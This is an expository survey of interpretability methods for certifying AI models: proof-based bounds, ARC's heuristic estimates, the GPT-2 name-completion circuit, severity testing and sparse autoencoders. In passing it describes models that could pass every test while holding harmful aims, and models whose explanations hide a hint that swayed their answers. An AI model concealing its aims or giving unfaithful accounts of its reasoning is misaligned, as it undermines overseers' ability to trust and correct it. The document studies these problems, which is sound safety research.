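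In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) proposed a third explanation, in which each neuron's weights come from a pair of vectors in a small set, and applying a permutation only rearranges the vectors within that set. In their main example, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network needs a neuron for each of the 25 ordered pairs. The explanation also accounts for why networks learn some matrix representations more often than others of the same size, a puzzle from the 2023 work. The rarer ones need larger sets and so more neurons, in one case 100 instead of 25.

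To turn this explanation into a bound, Wu and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate how far the right answer's score is ahead of the next best in the idealised network. The explanation implies a symmetry that makes this lead the same for every input, so one run is enough.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
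4. Count an input as correct if the lead is larger than that limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Brute force showed that all of them were fully accurate, taking 2.2 seconds per network on average. A computation based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound on accuracy of 50.4%, while a similar computation based on Stander's explanation gave 0% for every network. The new bound was at least 95% for 45 networks but zero for about half. When they inspected the networks with poor bounds, they found that many departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks with no such departure, the average bound was 91.7%.

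The third explanation is bolder than the other two because it implies both of the regularities that the earlier groups had found and adds claims about how the neurons work together. All the networks that Wu and colleagues examined have both regularities, but only about half fit the third explanation. Even so, Wu and colleagues could not derive a useful bound from the two more cautious explanations.

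Still, a bound of zero is weak evidence against an explanation, because whoever translates the explanation into a computation may make more pessimistic assumptions than necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may have happened with Stander's explanation. Interventions on the network, by contrast, can support an explanation that is wrong. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not work as Stander's explanation requires, the results still supported the explanation.

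### Estimates that assume no hidden structure

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, considers proofs unworkable for large neural networks. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024), the problem is that a proof has to cover every way parts of a network could interact, even if most interactions don't matter. Proving that something has no structure is generally hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of pi are zeros, but a tenth is a sensible estimate as long as nobody has found a pattern.

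ARC wants to make such estimates for networks. Researchers would start from the structure they know about, assume there is no more, and revise the estimate if someone finds more. ARC tried this on the network that finds the largest number. Its estimate, which roughly follows the cubic proof, came much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds did. But such an estimate, unlike a proved bound, can be too high. This is a serious drawback for certifying a model as aligned, where the worry is that the model has structure nobody has found.

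ARC also distinguishes its estimates, which it calls mechanistic, from sampling. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher gives the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. Suppose we want to know what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 have an even number of prime factors, and find that 550 out of 1,000 random ones do. Sampling gives an estimate of 55%. A mechanistic estimate starts from 50%, because we know no reason for even or odd counts to be more common, and corrects only for the 1,000 numbers checked, which gives about 50.000005%. Under this rule, good behaviour in every test is not enough reason to trust a model.

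### Surprise accounting

Surprise accounting, ARC's measure of an explanation's quality, offers one way to weigh proof length against tightness. It adds up, in bits, how many arbitrary details the explanation relies on and how surprising the behaviour remains given the explanation. ARC's example is a random-looking circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of its eight true-or-false inputs.

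| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE for three of four input pairs | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half is an OR in the other, so the halves always disagree | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The second and third columns correspond to proof length and tightness. Because both are in bits, a researcher can add them, much as in rules based on description length. But the number of bits depends on what else the researcher thinks the circuit could have been. Noticing the OR gate takes 1 bit if the only alternative was an AND gate, and 1.58 bits if there were three equally likely kinds of gate. Researchers have no settled way to choose these alternatives, just as Levi's rule left the choice of partition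 to the inquirer.

In ARC's *AlgZoo*, researchers apply this measure to tiny trained networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They consider a network fully understood if the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. For a network with 10 parameters and two input numbers, their explanation costs about 40 bits:

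- 14 bits for checking the signs and sizes of its parameters
- 4 bits for comparing pairs of coefficients
- 22 bits for two pairs of coefficients that are equal to within about 1 part in 2,000

From this they estimate an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. They think 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation done during training.

The largest network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. In a network with 432 parameters, the researchers worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do, but they could not turn this into an accuracy estimate that competes with sampling.

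### Random networks and trained ones

ARC has got much further with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study simple layered networks with random weights. They calculate how the distribution of internal values changes from layer to layer, without running any input through the network. They start with averages and correlations, and add more complex dependencies if they need more precision.

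In networks with 256 neurons per layer, this method beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers, and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. The method is particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. That many samples would most likely include no such event. If researchers could do this for trained models, they could estimate the risk of a catastrophic action that has never occurred in testing.

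But the guarantees cover only random weights, and training gives a network the structure that matters for safety. The researchers also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This worked slightly less well than ordinary training, possibly because the network was no longer random once training had begun. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* (2025) provides some evidence from trained networks. It covers earlier tests on transformers with one to four layers, in which methods that use a network's internals estimated the probability of rare outputs better than plain sampling did. ARC then turned to random networks to develop the theory.

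To extend the theory to trained models, ARC plans to watch training, record structure as it forms, and pass this information to the estimator. The ARC researcher admits that the group doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial case of this kind. In *returning to arc* (2026), Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of networks exist, but he sees a less than 50% chance that finding an explanation for a behaviour is not much harder than producing the behaviour by training.

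### Proofs about parts of language models

Attempts to extend proofs to language models have so far produced useful bounds only for single layers. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how researchers could automatically generate compact proofs from a crosscoder, a tool that describes a network's internal values at many layers with one shared list of features. The worst-case error at each layer is the previous layer's error times the most that the layer can stretch a difference, plus a new error. If each of 12 layers could double a difference and added an error of 0.01, the worst-case error after the last layer would be about 41.

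For a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the resulting bound is informative within some layers but not for the whole model. Part of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty for such overlaps. Keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. They still describe the procedure as "not yet practically applicable to large models".

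Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on the error of the explanation itself. Researchers often read features off a sparse autoencoder or similar network that stands in for part of the model. Ladner and Althoff calculate how far the stand-in's output can be from the model's own values when someone replaces words in a sentence with synonyms. They found large gaps in GPT-2, especially in later layers. A direct search for bad cases also found larger errors in those layers, so overly cautious proofs do not explain the pattern.

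Retraining the stand-in at one layer to lower the bound reduced it by about 90%. Even then, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features that they would stay in the top 20 after such changes in wording. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, since replacing one word with a synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time. The guarantees also cover only variations on particular sentences, one layer at a time. *BlockCert* (2025) combines certificates for each block of a transformer into one for the whole model, but only for a given set of prompts.

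### Specifying what to prove

Gross and colleagues' template works for any property that researchers can write as a formula for scoring the model's outputs. For the largest of four numbers, the formula gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nobody has such a formula for "aligned", and a tight bound on accuracy would not show that a model is aligned, since it could answer every test question correctly and still have harmful aims.

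ARC's programme has the same gap. It needs a mathematically defined function that scores how good a model's outputs are, and the ARC researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. The researcher favours an AI that helps users according to their current preferences and leaves hard questions to their later judgement. The function would then have to distinguish outputs that make the world better from outputs that only make the user think it is better. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe may be easier, but researchers would still have to define "catastrophe" and describe the inputs the model will receive once people use it.

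## The name-completion circuit in GPT-2: what a high test score certifies

Nobody can yet prove a useful bound for a whole language model, so researchers support explanations of these models with test scores. Many of the scores come from one small task, called indirect object identification. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

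GPT-2 small is good at completing these sentences with the right name. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 100,000 of them, built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On average, the right name scored 3.56 higher, and a gap of that size makes it about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

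### The 2022 circuit and its three tests

A short algorithm solves the task: list the names, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 small does this with 26 of its 144 attention heads, in three main steps:

1. **Duplicate token heads** work at the second "John". They detect that the name has occurred before and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
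2. **S-inhibition heads** (S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns the next group of heads away from "John".
3. **Name mover heads** copy whichever name they attend to into the output. Because of the second step, that is mostly "Mary".

The other heads help to detect the repetition, lower the right answer's score, or serve as backups. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the lead surprisingly fell by only 5%, because the backups took over. They suspect that the backups come from training with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so favors redundancy.

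To disable a head, they replaced its output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes the information about which name repeats. They then tested the circuit in three ways:

- **Faithfulness**, here in a narrower sense than elsewhere, asks whether the circuit does the task as well as the whole network. With every head outside the circuit disabled, the lead was 87% of the original.
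- **Completeness** asks whether the circuit and the network still behave alike after the researchers disable the same heads in both. For random sets of heads and for whole groups, the differences were small. But a search for the worst set found a difference of 3.09, nearly as large as the original lead.
- **Minimality** asks whether every head in the circuit matters. Each one changed the lead by at least 1% of its original size once the researchers had disabled a suitable set of other heads.

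Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the backups or the heads that push against the right answer. Its lead was within 0.1 of the full network's, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit, so faithfulness gave no reason to prefer the larger circuit. The completeness tests did, because disabling random sets of heads or whole groups showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete. But the search for the worst set found large differences between each circuit and the full network.

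### Confidence bounds that survive early stopping

A score like 87% is an average over a sample, and researchers often watch that average during testing. Someone who recomputes a 95% confidence interval after every batch and stops as soon as it looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides bounds that remain valid however often the tester checks the results and whenever they stop.

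The simpler kind of bound starts from a standard interval. For n independent tests with scores between 0 and 1, and an allowed error rate δ, the interval extends by √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) on either side of the average. Asiaee gives the look after the nth test its own, much smaller error rate:

δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²).

These rates add up to δ over infinitely many looks, so the probability that any interval misses the true average is at most δ. This guarantee requires wider intervals. At an error rate of 5% and 2,000 tests, the margin grows from 0.030 to 0.070.

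The other kind of bound relies on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, suppose a gambler starts with one dollar and bets on whether each new score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. So the tester can rule out every m for which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, the tester can rule out wrong values after fewer tests. For circuits in GPT-2 small, the margin after 2,000 tests was only about 0.005.

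In each of these tests, Asiaee runs the model on a corrupted version of a sentence, copies in the values that the circuit's heads had on the original sentence, and measures how much of the lost lead returns, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Circuit | Tests needed to certify 0.90 | Tests needed to certify 0.95 | Average recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 110 | 840 | 0.964 |
| 7 heads | 118 | 1,545 | 0.959 |
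| 9 heads | 104 | 413 | 0.970 |
| 11 heads | 104 | 369 | 0.971 |
| 13 heads | 102 | 357 | 0.972 |

### Three heads or thirteen

The three heads in the smallest circuit are the name movers. An account with 13 heads is bolder because it also has to explain how the model selects the name to copy. Both circuits pass at 0.90 after about 100 tests, so the tests might seem to support the bolder account's additional claims.

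The 13-head circuit would pass this test even if its ten additional heads did nothing. Copying in their values would then change nothing, and the recovery would stay at 0.964. The name movers come near the end of the computation, so their values on the original sentence already reflect whatever earlier heads computed. A hypothesis that was completely wrong about how the model detects the repeated name could therefore get the same score.

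The difference of 0.008 is the only evidence in these scores for the extra heads. With margins of about 0.005, the two intervals overlap, and the 7-head circuit scored slightly lower than the 3-head one. A tester could settle whether the difference is real by running both circuits on the same tests, and Asiaee's method covers such paired comparisons. But even a real difference would show only that the extra heads have a small effect that the name movers' values don't already include, not what those heads compute.

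Wang's minimality test is more useful here, because a head with no effect would fail it.

### One simplified network, two scores

A certificate also applies only to the kind of test that produced it. Asiaee shows this with a network that classifies handwritten digits. One simplified version keeps 256 of the 512 units in a layer, the ones whose activity varies most. In each test, every kept unit has a fixed chance of being set, in both networks, to the value it takes on a different image. The test then checks whether the two networks still predict the same digit.

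When the chance is one in ten, the networks agree on 99.0% of tests, and 64 tests are enough to certify 90%. When it is one in two, they agree on only 68.9%, and none of the simplified networks Asiaee tried can be certified at 90%. The chance also affects how the methods compare. With 128 units and a chance of one in ten, a method that merges units scores 0.956, against 0.917 for the method that keeps the most variable ones. At one in two, they score 0.483 and 0.493, which is too close to rank them.

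Neither rate is right for every purpose. Swapping half the units mixes two images into an internal state that may never occur in normal use, so a low score there may not matter to someone who only wants the simplified network to classify digits. But an explanation meant to describe the mechanism should remain accurate under stronger interventions too. For a decision about releasing a model, the relevant tests would resemble the situations the model will face, but nobody can randomly sample those in advance.

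A score from the original templates, however precise, also applies only to inputs like them. When Wang and colleagues added a second mention of the right name, for example by inserting "Mary had a good day" between the sentence about the store and the one in which John hands over the milk, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. In these sentences the S-inhibition heads also attend to the second "Mary", a behavior the original analysis did not cover.

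### Severity

Popper wanted theories to face severe tests, but he never fully worked out what makes a test severe. The philosopher Deborah Mayo has developed the idea for statistics. According to Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, data support a hypothesis only if two conditions hold:

1. The data agree with the hypothesis.
2. If the hypothesis were false, it would very probably not have passed the test so well.

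The 13-head account meets the first condition. For everything it adds to the name movers, it fails the second.

Severity measures how thoroughly tests have probed a hypothesis, not how probable it is. A bolder hypothesis is less probable, but tests have more ways to refute it. In the book excerpt *Excursion 2 Tour II (3rd stop)* (2018), Mayo argues that a bolder theory may therefore earn higher severity than a modest one if it survives testing. This holds only if the tests check the bolder theory's additional claims, which Asiaee's recovery tests do not.

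One of the 2022 experiments does test an early step of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues claimed that the heads that detect the repetition pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. When they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences where the position was different, the lead fell by at least 88% as much as when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs. When they used sentences with a different name in the same position, it fell by less than 8% as much. If the heads had passed on the name, the results should have been reversed. This is much better evidence for that step than a recovery of 0.972.

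The experiment with the second "Mary" is also a fairly severe test, but of a weaker claim. As a control, Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned John again, and the model then preferred the wrong name only 0.4% of the time. So merely adding a sentence did not cause the errors. This supports the claim that the model relies on repetition, but not any claim about which heads detect it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

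Mayo also warns against treating a win over one rival hypothesis as a severe test. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black" and fits "90% of swans are white", but it hardly tests the second claim, because many other percentages also fit. Similarly, beating a random selection of heads hardly tests a proposed circuit, because many other circuits would also beat it.

Many Bayesians reject severity as a measure of evidence because they think evidence depends only on how probable the observed data are under each hypothesis, not on how the tester decided when to stop. They would agree that a recovery above 0.90 is no evidence for the account of the ten idle heads, because it is just as likely if that account is wrong. But they would reject Asiaee's correction for repeated looks as irrelevant to what the data show. Mayo replies that a tester who can stop, select and search freely will often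 get impressive results for false hypotheses. This seems a serious concern in interpretability, where researchers may try hundreds of locations before they report one.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

If incompatible explanations all pass the same test, false explanations pass it, so the test is not severe. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for each of the two cases in which only one is true.

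Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit that can be made by deleting parts of the network and found 85 that still compute XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the neurons in each circuit as logic gates and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched the network for places where each would fit. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

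Not all of these explanations conflict. Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to produce the answer. Each circuit passes the faithfulness test and is part of the mechanism. Calling either one the whole mechanism would be a mistake, which the completeness test would catch. Some of the 85 circuits may overlap or back each other up in this way. But this would not reconcile the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, which disagree about what the same neurons compute.

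XOR is also a simple task with only four possible inputs, so tests on it can rule out few explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell as gates were added, up to about four. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Language models do far more than compute XOR, but they are also far larger, and it is unclear which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

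They discuss several replies. One is to prefer the simplest explanation, but in their experiments simplicity did not single out one candidate. Another is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for every part of the network and justifying each omission, or passing several kinds of test. A third is to accept any explanation that lets people predict and control the network, whether or not it is unique. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities and make the same predictions.

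The pragmatic reply works for someone who is debugging a model and can check the result, but it is less convincing for certification. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every prediction, whereas two explanations of a network may agree on the inputs tested and differ on others.

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* tests only whether two models work in the same way, so it doesn't have to choose between explanations. The method makes variants of each model by changing parts that don't matter for the task. It then checks whether a model's internal values resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other model. Two models score 1 if there is no difference. On the name task, scores averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. Earlier studies had already found that the two families use different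 circuits, so the method passed a test it could have failed. However, it uses the circuits from those studies to decide which parts don't matter, so it is not an independent check on them.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

The test becomes even weaker when researchers may also learn a mapping of any complexity between the network's values and the algorithm's variables. Sutter and colleagues proved that such a mapping can fit almost any algorithm to almost any network. Their proof assumes, among other things, that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that suitable values at each layer can produce any answer. Under these assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can in effect compute the answer the algorithm requires and the values that produce it.

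Untrained language models reached perfect interchange accuracy on this same name task. The algorithm being tested for had one internal variable, which recorded whether the person giving the drink was the first or the second of the two people named. No network that meets the assumptions could fail this test, so it has no severity.

Sutter and colleagues offer two partial answers. The mappings scored low on names absent from their training data, so a tester can restore some severity by holding back part of the vocabulary. They also compared mappings of different complexity on a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, which starts to learn the task at around training step 3,000. A complex mapping fitted almost perfectly from the start of training. A linear mapping approached a perfect fit only at the end, roughly in line with the model's own performance. The linear test therefore did fail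 on a network that could not do the task.

Still, the linear mapping sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have learned part of the task too. And if a network stores a variable non-linearly, a linear test would reject a true explanation. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings but say they cannot formally justify the preference. These problems don't affect Wang's circuit or Asiaee's scores for circuits in GPT-2 small, because both concern particular heads and involve no learned mapping.

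### Deciding in advance what would refute a claim

Two papers from 2026 propose stricter standards. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before anyone can use them to evaluate models. They think many current claims fall short, because changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, works on some inputs but not on similar ones, or has the same effect as changing a quite different feature. They say a refutable claim needs a stable component, predicted effects, and clear criteria for success and failure.

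Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, turns this kind of demand into a procedure. The study adds a false hint to multiple-choice questions, saying that an expert has chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this raises the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When the models explain their answers, they rarely mention the hint. Eftekharizadeh asks whether the hint nevertheless influences the computation that produces the explanation, and pairs each usual kind of evidence with a control that would undermine it:

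| Evidence that the explanation uses the hint | Result that would undermine it |
|---|---|
| A few components carry most of the effect | Other components of similar general importance carry as much |
| Copying values from the answer into the explanation changes it | Values from a run with a different hint change it just as much |
| A direction in the internal values predicts the hint, and changing it has an effect | A direction fitted to scrambled hint labels has an equal effect |

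Eftekharizadeh fixed the methods, controls and decision rules before looking at the test data, and analysed each test set once. In the strongest case, a direction predicted the hint with an R² of 0.95, and in all three runs, changing that direction had a larger effect than changing a comparable random one. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels produced 61% to 76% of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the hint named. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control edits differed in size, which weakens that result.

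The first control in the table would suit the 13-head circuit. A tester could combine the name movers with ten other heads from the same layers, matched for general importance, and check whether recovery also reaches 0.972.

Rubin (2025) argues that preregistration, or publishing a plan before the study, does not make it easier to judge severity in Popper's sense. It also does not help with severity in Mayo's sense, Rubin argues, if researchers may depart from the plan after seeing the data, because nobody knows how often they would do so or how many more errors would result. Eftekharizadeh's rules partly meet the second objection because they allow changes during development but not after a failed test.

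A plan also cannot make a test severe if the answer is already public, because an AI system that seems to rediscover the circuit may be remembering it. *Interpretability in the Wild* is well known, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which OpenAI's GPT-5 describes the circuit's main groups of heads and refers to the published work, which it wrongly credits to Anthropic.

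Eftekharizadeh's standard is deliberately one-sided. It treats a claim that fails its control as "not established" rather than false, because the hint could still act through a part of the network or a type of encoding that the study did not test. The standard therefore offers little support for the claims of absence that developers have to accept before releasing a model.

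## Lists of features: choosing the trade-off by hand or by description length

The name-completion circuit explains only one task. To find out what a model represents on any text, researchers have usually used a sparse autoencoder, which turns the activity at one place in a network into a short list of features. At the word "Canada", for example, the list might contain "country", "North America" and "noun". The autoencoder produces a list for every input, but each list leaves out part of the activity. The explanation is therefore broad but lossy, and someone has to decide how much it may leave out.

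### The sparsity weight

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train separately from the model. Its encoder turns the model's activity x (768 numbers for each token in GPT-2 small) into strengths for thousands of features, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has a fixed direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂. The set of directions is called the dictionary. In the basic version, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe it in *SAEBench*, training minimises

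loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty for long lists, weighted by λ. Suppose a feature has true strength s, and its direction has length 1 and doesn't overlap with any other. The loss is then lowest when the reported strength is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 2, a feature of strength 5 is listed as 4, and one of strength 0.8 is left off the list.

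So λ has much the same role as φ, the weight on errors in measures of truthlikeness. Researchers have to choose λ because the loss doesn't determine it, and the same is true of φ in those measures. Many newer designs drop λ and fix the number of active features directly, but researchers still have to pick that number.

### What a shorter list costs

Shorter lists reconstruct the activity less well. To measure how much this affects the model's predictions, researchers replace the original activity with the reconstruction. The "loss recovered" score is 1 if the predictions are as good as before and 0 if they are as bad as when the activity is set to zero. A high score can still mean noticeably worse predictions. If the model's prediction loss is normally 3, rises to 10 with zeros and is 3.35 with the reconstruction, the score is 0.95, but the model typically gives the correct next token about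 30% less probability than before.

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 sparse autoencoders with between about 20 and 1,000 active features. They measured readability by having a language model describe a feature, then use the description to pick out the 4 passages among 14 that had been chosen because they activate it. Shorter lists were often more readable, while longer ones were more faithful to the model. The best length depended on the purpose:

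| Purpose | Active features that work best |
|---|---|
| Readable features | often fewer |
| A compromise across measures | 50 to 150 |
| Recognising labelled concepts from a few features | about 200 |
| Changing one attribute of a city or person but not others | above 400 |
| Reconstructing the activity | as many as possible |

The figure of 200 comes from *Sparse but Wrong*, in which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) tested dictionaries for two small language models. They argue that most published sparse autoencoders use lists that are too short, and that the harm goes beyond missing detail. To show this, they made artificial data from 50 known features, with an average of 11 active at a time, and trained a sparse autoencoder to use only 5 at a time. Its reconstruction error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing exactly the right features under the same limit.

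The wrong dictionary reconstructed better because it mixed features. If two features often occur together and only one fits on the list, the reconstruction improves when the listed one includes some of the other. Features that rarely occur together also get mixed, but with a minus sign. A feature for French poetry might then include a negative component of the Harry Potter feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when the limit is below the true number, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. A researcher who then compares dictionaries of equal list length by reconstruction error, as is common, would reject the correct one.

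They suggest choosing the length at which the dictionary's directions overlap least. This recovers the right length in the artificial data. In one of the language models, though, the overlap is nearly the same over a wide range of lengths, so the method is better at ruling out very short lists than at finding the best length.

A readable list of features is weak evidence that the model learned to use them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) lists sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

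### Counting the explanation and its errors in bits

One way to avoid setting an exchange rate by hand is to measure both sides in the same unit. Under the principle of minimum description length, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, the best explanation is the one that minimises

bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors.

We can imagine sending someone the data as an explanation plus corrections for its errors. A more detailed explanation takes longer to send but leaves fewer errors to correct. ARC's surprise accounting has the same trade-off.

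Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to dictionaries. For each active feature, the sender has to say which one it is and how strong it is. If the dictionary has D features, L of them are active, and each strength takes B bits, the length per token is at most about

L × (B + log₂ D).

A larger dictionary can shorten the list of features, but each feature then takes more bits to identify. The table compares a published sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 with two extremes, using 7 bits for each number.

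| What the sender transmits for each token | Bits |
|---|---|
| 65 active features from a dictionary of 25,000 | 1,405 |
| All 768 raw values | 5,376 |
| One entry from a dictionary of all possible 128-token texts | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the last row, but that figure comes from multiplying B by log₂ D, whereas their formula adds them. When they are added, the sparse autoencoder still has the shortest description, but by a smaller margin.

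They then used description length to choose among dictionaries for images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. Features looked like small fragments of digits in dictionaries with long lists, and like whole digits from the training images in those with very short lists. The dictionary with the shortest description had lists of intermediate length, and its features looked like pen strokes, which many digits share.

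Description length can also limit feature splitting, in which a dictionary gives separate entries to variants of one feature. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens. A dictionary can list A and B, or it can split them into "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always makes lists shorter, because a token with both features needs one entry instead of two. But it doesn't always save bits:

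| Tokens with both features | Bits per token without splitting | Bits per token with splitting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.94 | 0.69 |

It is worth having an entry for "both" only if the two features occur together often enough.

### What the coding scheme leaves open

The figures in the last table assume that the sender encodes each feature separately. A code that accounted for how often A and B occur together would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, 0.94 in the first case and 0.68 in the second, so it would give no reason to prefer either. Ayonrinde and colleagues defend separate coding by arguing that people should be able to understand each feature on its own. This requirement is sensible, but it comes from readers' needs, not from the description-length principle. Ayonrinde and colleagues also describe a hierarchical code that favours yet another dictionary.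 In this code, the sender mentions "bird" only after "animal".

Another choice is whether to count the dictionary in the description length. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave it out because, with enough data, it adds a negligible number of bits per token. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary takes about 134 million bits, which is 134 bits per token for a million tokens of text but only 0.27 for 500 million. However, this reasoning fails for dictionaries that grow with the data. If a dictionary had a separate entry for each of 500 million tokens, 29 bits would be enough to identify any entry, and it would seem to be a far better explanation than the sparse autoencoder. But it saves nothing once the dictionary is counted, because each token adds a 5,376-bit entry.

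The treatment of errors matters most. Ayonrinde and colleagues set a maximum error and look for the shortest description that stays below it, rather than converting errors into bits. The sparse autoencoder in the GPT-2 comparison accounts for 93% of the variance in the activity, while sending the raw values loses almost nothing. If the remaining error is spread evenly over the 768 values and the sender must correct it to the same precision as the raw values, each correction takes about 5.1 bits, which adds about 3,900 bits per token. The total is then about 5,300 bits, hardly less than the 5,376 for the raw values. So this sparse autoencoder compresses the activity by three quarters if the receiver tolerates the error, but by only about 1% if the sender must correct it.

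Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a fixed maximum error cannot determine the right list length for a dictionary of a given size, because shorter lists have larger errors and no longer qualify for comparison.

Minimum description length therefore replaces λ with several other choices. This is some progress, because a user can say what size of error would matter for a given purpose, while hardly anyone has a view on what λ should be.

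### A price for complexity based on prediction

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober defended a price for complexity that depends on neither taste nor a code, in *How to Tell When Simpler … Theories Will Provide More Accurate Predictions* (1994). They relied on a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973. The argument goes as follows:

1. A scientist fits a model with k adjustable numbers to some data. The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the data, measures the fit.
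2. The adjustable numbers adapt to accidents in the data as well as to real patterns. On average, each one improves the fit to the old data by half a unit compared with its ideal value, and worsens the prediction of new data by half a unit.
3. The fit to the old data therefore overstates the fit to an equally large set of new data by k units on average.
4. So log-likelihood − k is an unbiased estimate of how well the fitted model will predict.

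On this view, simplicity matters because complex models overfit, and the penalty of one unit per adjustable number follows from the aim of predicting well. A false but simple model can predict better than a true one with many adjustable numbers when there is too little data to estimate them all. This is a principled reason to use some broad, lossy explanations.

The theorem assumes that the new data come from the same source as the old, and that there is enough data for the estimates to vary around their ideal values in roughly a bell curve. For the penalty to be exactly 1, the model must also be able to come close to the process that produced the data. The estimate is right only on average, so a researcher who picks the best of hundreds of models will tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

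The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978, has a larger penalty. It subtracts half the natural logarithm of the number of observations, n, for each adjustable number. Schwarz was instead estimating how probable the data are under the model as a whole, averaged over all the values its adjustable numbers might have. As n grows, the part of each number's possible range that fits the data well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which lowers the logarithm of the average by about ½ ln n. Rissanen arrived at the same term by asking how precisely a sender should state each number.

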